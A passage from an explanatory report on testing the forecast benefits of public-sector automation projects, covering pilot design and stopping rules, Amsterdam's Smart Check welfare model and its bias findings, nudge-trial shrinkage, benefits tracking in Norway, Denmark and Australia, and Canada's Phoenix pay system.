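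A government could avoid this problem by reviewing a random half of its medium-sized projects, but the trial would have to be large. If review reduced the share of projects over budget from 20% to 10%, the trial would need about 400 projects to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Half of those would be reviewed, and the Danish council took 14 years to carry out about that many risk assessments (203).

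Researchers could also test the effect of outside review in Denmark by comparing projects costing between 15 million and 50 million kroner before and after the threshold rose, provided somebody keeps recording the results of those that no longer go to the council.

The lack of proof should limit claims about what reviews achieve, but it is a poor reason to skip them. If a review of the invented agency's project cost £100,000, it would pay for itself by raising the chance of stopping a worthless £30 million system by a third of a percentage point. The review would have to take place before the agency signed the main contract, and someone would have to be willing to act on it.

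### Questions for the agency

A reviewer with only a few days should spend little time checking the spreadsheet's arithmetic, which is probably correct. These questions are more likely to change the answer.

1. What did the first version of the forecast look like? The reviewer should see every version with its date, and ask why each large figure changed.
2. Which 250 posts will go, and when? If the managers of those teams have not agreed to a plan, the £12 million a year is not yet a cashable saving.
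3. When will the benefits start? The original forecast has the full £17 million arriving in the first year. If nothing arrives that year and half arrives in the second, five-year benefits fall from £85 million to £59.5 million, and the ratio from 1.9 to 1.3.
4. Has anyone else already counted this money? Another fraud programme may expect to recover the same overpayments, or the finance ministry may already have taken the staff saving out of the agency's budget.
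5. How many flags were correct in a random sample of ordinary claims? A supplier's test on selected old cases does not answer this.
6. What did the lawyers advise? The reviewer should read the advice itself, since a summary in the business case can leave out the doubt that matters most.
7. Which reference classes did the team try, and what ratio did each give? A team that shows only one may have chosen it for the result.
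8. Which earlier recommendations did the agency reject, and who decided? The reviewer should put the unresolved ones in front of whoever approves the money.

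## Measuring the benefit in a pilot and after launch

A reviewer can ask the invented agency where its 80% came from. The agency can test that figure by running a pilot, in which the system handles some real claims before anyone commits to the rest. Many pilots show only that the software works and that staff like it. To test the forecast, a pilot has to produce results that could show the forecast is wrong.

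### Designing a pilot that can fail

The agency should first convert its forecast into minutes saved per claim, which a pilot can measure. An officer's time costs 50p a minute, so across a million claims each minute saved per claim is worth £500,000 a year. The original forecast of £12 million requires an average saving of 24 minutes per claim, including claims that the system passes to an officer. The corrected figure of £7.5 million requires 15 minutes. If staff time were the only benefit, the project would need to save 18 minutes per claim to cover its £45 million of costs. If building the system cost £63 million, the public-sector mean, it would need to save 31 minutes. Officers now spend only 30 minutes on a claim, so in that case no pilot result could justify the project on staff time alone.

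Before the pilot starts, the agency needs a baseline measurement of how things work now. It should time officers on a random sample of claims, because the 30-minute figure may be a manager's guess. If claims really take 22 minutes, saving 24 minutes per claim is impossible. The agency should also record the error rate, the length of the queue and the number of appeals.

Comparing the pilot with a baseline doesn't separate the system's effect from the effects of other changes. Suppose the average time falls from 30 minutes to 20 during the pilot, but a simpler form introduced in the same month accounts for four of the ten minutes. The agency can isolate the system's effect by sending a random half of the pilot's claims to the system and the other half to officers working as before, much as the Dane County bail trial did with hearings. The new form then affects both halves equally, and nobody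 can pick the easy claims for the system.

The pilot also has to be large enough to measure the benefits precisely. If the time per claim has a standard deviation of 30 minutes, a pilot with 500 claims in each half would measure the saving to within about 4 minutes, which is too imprecise to tell a saving of 15 minutes from one of 18. With 5,000 claims in each half, the margin is about 1 minute. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in errors from 5% to 3%, the agency would have to recheck about 1,500 claims from each half. No affordable pilot can measure a 2% chance of a £500 million failure, so the agency has to estimate that risk some other way.

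The agency should measure the results from records, because the trials of office software and programming tools showed that people can badly misjudge the time they save. It can log the minutes officers spend on each claim, including corrections and complaints, and follow the claim until the deadline for appeal has passed. Staff who recheck decisions shouldn't know which half a claim came from. For the fraud model, the agency should also investigate a random sample of claims that the model did not flag, because otherwise it won't learn what the model missed.

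Finally, the agency should write down a stopping rule before it sees any results. It could agree to stop if the saving is below 18 minutes after 10,000 claims, or if the system makes more errors than officers do, and it could give the decision to someone outside the project team. Without a fixed end, a team can extend a disappointing pilot until the results improve. Frequent checking also makes false positives more likely. If the system makes no difference, an agency that tests the results ten times and stops at the first statistically significant difference has about a 19% chance of finding one, compared with 5% for a single test.

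### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone applied for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looked for irregularities and sent suspicious applications to investigators, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a scoring model that would take over the first screening. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people and find more real errors, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In one document, the city forecast that the model would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

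The city knew about the childcare benefits scandal and took unusual care. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 facts such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits but leaving out gender and nationality, and chose a type of model that staff could inspect. It also consulted its Participation Council, a group of benefit recipients and advocates. In March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, arguing that the model was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other variables in response, but continued the experiment.

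Officials then ran the first model on almost a year of past applications, and experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

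To correct this, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to the others, and it did the opposite among cases that hadn't. Afterwards the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of each group.

This success depended on the city's definition of fairness. The first model wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch citizenship and 13.7% of Dutch applicants, so by that measure it was unfair to the non-Dutch. But among the applicants it flagged, 33% of the non-Dutch and 40% of the Dutch were flagged wrongly, which looks unfair to the Dutch. The city used the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Reweighting narrowed the gap on that measure and widened it on the other. Lighthouse Reports also found that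 reweighting made the model less fair to full-time parents.

The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few governments do before they automate a decision.

| Who screened the applications | Groups more likely to be wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
| First model, on past applications | Men and non-Dutch nationals |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Men, with little difference by nationality |
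| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Women and Dutch nationals |

Before the pilot, the city told the public in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model was better than a staff member at judging which applications deserved investigation. In mid-2023 the model screened nearly 1,600 live applications. According to Lighthouse Reports, the number of investigations mostly rose, and the chance that one would find a real problem barely changed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

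The extra investigations probably arose because more than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of ordinary applicants. A model trained on such data will tend to flag too many people unless somebody raises the score at which it flags them. Lighthouse Reports considers this easy to fix, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

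The city's own account is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile because the pilot had no comparison group. The model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could compare its results only with those from earlier months. If caseworkers had screened a random half of the applications, the city would have had a much better comparison.

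The pilot was also small for a test of fairness. Suppose the model flagged 10% of the 1,600 applicants and half of those flags were wrong, for a total of 80 wrong flags. If men and women applied in equal numbers, a 22% difference would mean 44 women and 36 men were wrongly flagged. Even with a fair model, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about four times in ten.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain that the model didn't discriminate. The project team had wanted about 12 more months. Ending the pilot was defensible, but no pilot can provide certainty. The city could have decided beforehand how large a difference between groups it would accept, then run the pilot long enough to measure the actual difference.

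The city estimated that it had spent about €535,000, but the figure is uncertain because existing staff did much of the work. That is less than three months of the forecast saving of €2.4 million a year, so the pilot was a cheap way to avoid relying on that saving. The Pulitzer Center reports that some council members thought the money would have been better spent on staff to contact residents in person. The city went back to screening by caseworkers, which its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals.

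### Why good results shrink

Even a successful pilot can overstate what the full system will achieve. Some of the best data on this come from trials of nudges, which are small changes, such as a reminder or a clearer letter, that encourage people to act without forcing or paying them. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared nudge trials from academic journals with 126 trials by two American government units. The table adds details from the paper's 2020 version.

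| | Academic journals | Government units |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| People | About 505,000 | More than 23 million |
| Median number of people receiving a nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Effect that a typical trial could reliably detect | 6.3 percentage points | 0.8 points |
| Average effect | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |

The government trials found an average effect about one sixth as large as the academic trials did. Much of the difference arises because journals mainly published trials whose estimates were inflated by chance. If a nudge raises the share of people who get a vaccine by 1.4 points, an academic trial of typical size will find a statistically significant effect only if chance pushes its estimate above about 4.4 points, about three times the true effect. DellaVigna and Linos estimated in 2020 that a trial with no significant result had about a one in ten chance of being written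 up and published.

The 2020 version concluded that this selection, made worse by small samples, could account for the whole gap. The published version attributes about 70% of the gap to selection and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. For example, academics more often dealt with people in person, while the government units mostly sent letters and emails.

A department that runs ten small pilots and expands the most impressive one will overestimate that pilot's benefit in the same way. The two government units kept a record of every trial, and 87% of those trials had never appeared in an academic paper. A similar register of automation pilots would let officials see the failures as well. A department can get a figure free of this selection effect by repeating the winning pilot on new claims before it signs the main contract.

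DellaVigna and Linos also asked people to predict the average effect in the government trials. The median forecast was 4 points, almost three times the actual result. People who worked on nudges in practice had a median forecast of 1.95 points, probably because they had seen more results like these. An agency might therefore get a better forecast from officials who have measured earlier systems than from experts who have read about them.

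These findings don't show how much to discount the benefits measured in an automation pilot, because the government units did not repeat the academic trials and sending a letter is very different from automating a decision. But an automation pilot may still overstate the benefit, for example because the officers are keener, the claims are simpler or the supplier's engineers are close by. The agency can check by expanding in stages, choosing at random which offices go first and comparing them with the offices still waiting. If the saving is 20 minutes per claim in the first five offices and 14 in the next ten, the agency can stop before expanding to the rest.

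### Who checks the benefits after launch?

Once every office uses the system, there is no comparison group left, and the project team has usually moved on, so somebody else has to be responsible for the result. *Realising benefits in public IT projects* (Holgeid, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2022) studied ten Norwegian projects through documents, interviews and follow-up surveys. Projects did better when their planned benefits were specific, measurable and realistic and somebody was accountable for them. Benefit owners, the people responsible for making sure a benefit is realised, were most effective when they had a strong mandate, knew the field and could get others to pay attention. Organisations realised internal benefits most fully and benefits to wider society least.

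Ten projects are enough to suggest what to try, but too few to show how much it would help. With a sample that small, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically distinguishable from zero. It is also unclear whether specifying a benefit well helps to achieve it, because some benefits, such as lower postage costs, are easy both to specify and to achieve. Similarly, realistic targets are easier to meet partly because they are lower.

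Holgeid and Jørgensen, in *Benefits management and agile practices in software projects*, found a similar relationship when they surveyed 71 Norwegian software professionals. But the respondents reported the benefits they thought their clients had received, which is weaker evidence than a measurement. Appointing an owner costs so little that the invented agency should do it despite the weak evidence. The head of claims operations, who controls the 250 posts, is a better choice than the head of the IT project.

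In a larger before-and-after comparison from Denmark, Rigsrevisionen (2024) followed up its 2020 audit by examining 190 benefits from 36 projects that had reported since then.

| Status one year after the project ended | 2020 audit | 2024 follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Fully realised | 37% | 46% |
| Partly realised | 11% | 36% |
| Not realised | 20% | 8% |
| Not followed up | 32% | 11% |

Ministries now check many more of their benefits, which is an improvement. The share they report as at least partly realised rose from 48% to 82%, and Rigsrevisionen closed the case. However, most of that rise is in benefits that were only partly realised. Among the benefits that ministries checked, the share fully realised was 54% in the first audit and 52% in the second.

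The rules had also changed. Ministries used to fix their benefits by the end of a project, but they can now wait until they measure the results. The invented agency could forecast a cut of 250 posts, find that it had cut 78, set the benefit at 75 and report a success. The follow-up doesn't show that ministries did this, but the rule allows it. To get ministries to take more responsibility for their benefits, the finance ministry also recommended listing no more than four per project and reduced the documentation they have to submit. A shorter list is easier to manage, but ministries may keep the benefits they are surest of, so the 82% is weak evidence that forecasts have become more accurate.

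In Australia, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Major Digital Projects Report 2026* covers 103 projects worth more than A$9.7 billion. It rates the larger and more important ones by "delivery confidence", and 60% of those have one of the top two ratings. These ratings are predictions about projects still under way, so readers who want to know what benefits projects have already delivered need the results of finished ones.

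The Digital Transformation Agency's *How the Australian Government's digital projects are performing* (2026) reports that all 18 projects closed since the previous report were successful, but it gives no amounts for the benefits they delivered. It also reports that 40% of closed projects spent less than half of their budgets. Agencies closed some of these early because initial work had shown that the proposed solution was not viable. Closing such a project is a good decision and may deserve to count as a success, but it delivers none of the benefits in the original business case. The 100% success rate is therefore weak evidence that the forecasts were right.

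### Cutting the budget in advance

Taking the forecast saving out of an agency's budget before the system starts discourages exaggeration and stops managers from letting other work fill the freed time. This is the strongest way to turn a forecast into a cashable saving, but it relies on the forecast being right.

Suppose the ministry cuts £12 million and 250 posts from the agency, but the system frees only 156 posts' worth of time. The agency is then short of 94 posts, or about 150,000 hours a year, which is enough time for officers to decide 300,000 claims. Unless the agency finds other money, almost a third of the year's claims will still be waiting when the year ends.

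In 2016 the Canadian government launched the Phoenix pay system for its staff and centralised pay services for 46 departments and agencies, according to Hogan (2026), in *Opening Statement of Karen Hogan, Auditor General of Canada*. The expected saving was about C$70 million a year, according to an audit published in 2018. By the time Phoenix launched, the government had removed about 1,200 pay advisers' posts from departments and moved the work to a smaller central office. Employees were then overpaid, underpaid or not paid at all, and there were too few experienced advisers to correct the mistakes.

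| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Initial cost of Phoenix | C$309m |
| Expected saving | About C$70m a year |
| Cost of fixing its problems, as of June 2025 | More than C$5bn |
| Preliminary estimate for its replacement | More than C$4.2bn |

infonews.ca's *Auditor general to study the modernization of the federal pay system* gives the initial cost. GPA's *[Canada] Auditor General to probe federal pay system modernisation*, published by a payroll trade body, reports the C$5 billion figure from a senior official, which equals about 70 years of the expected saving. At a 2026 hearing published by openparliament.ca, a member of parliament gave a different breakdown, in which only C$2 billion of that went on solving problems, but this would still equal almost 30 years of savings.

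According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Opportunity to address risks before launching the government’s new pay system*, the cost estimate for the replacement system, Dayforce, leaves out what departments will spend on moving to it. Global News reports that Hogan called the figure "rough" and expects the real cost to be higher. In September 2025, more than 233,000 pay transactions were still in the backlog, affecting over 133,000 employees.

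Complicated pay rules also contributed to the problems, and one lesson the government drew was to simplify them before launching another system. Phoenix therefore can't show how much damage the early cuts did by themselves, or how often such cuts go wrong elsewhere. But it does show why cutting staff early is riskier than postponing the saving, since an agency can't quickly rehire people who knew how to do the work by hand.

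It is safer to agree in advance that the budget will fall, but to base the amount and date on what the agency measures. The ministry could wait until the system has run for six months with neither the queue nor the number of errors above the baseline, then remove posts in stages. Keeping all 250 posts for those six months would cost the invented agency £6 million. Because this is expensive and making the cuts depend on results gives managers a reason to delay, the ministry should also set a date by which the agency must either make the saving or explain publicly why it can't.

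All of this requires a baseline, and Canada did not yet have a complete one for Dayforce when the auditors reported. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026) briefing repeats the auditors' recommendation that the department develop a way to tell whether processing pay will cost less under Dayforce than under Phoenix. In January 2026 the department shortened the move to Dayforce by about three years, partly to avoid the cost of running two pay systems at once. It therefore has less time to measure the cost of a transaction under Phoenix while that system is still running.
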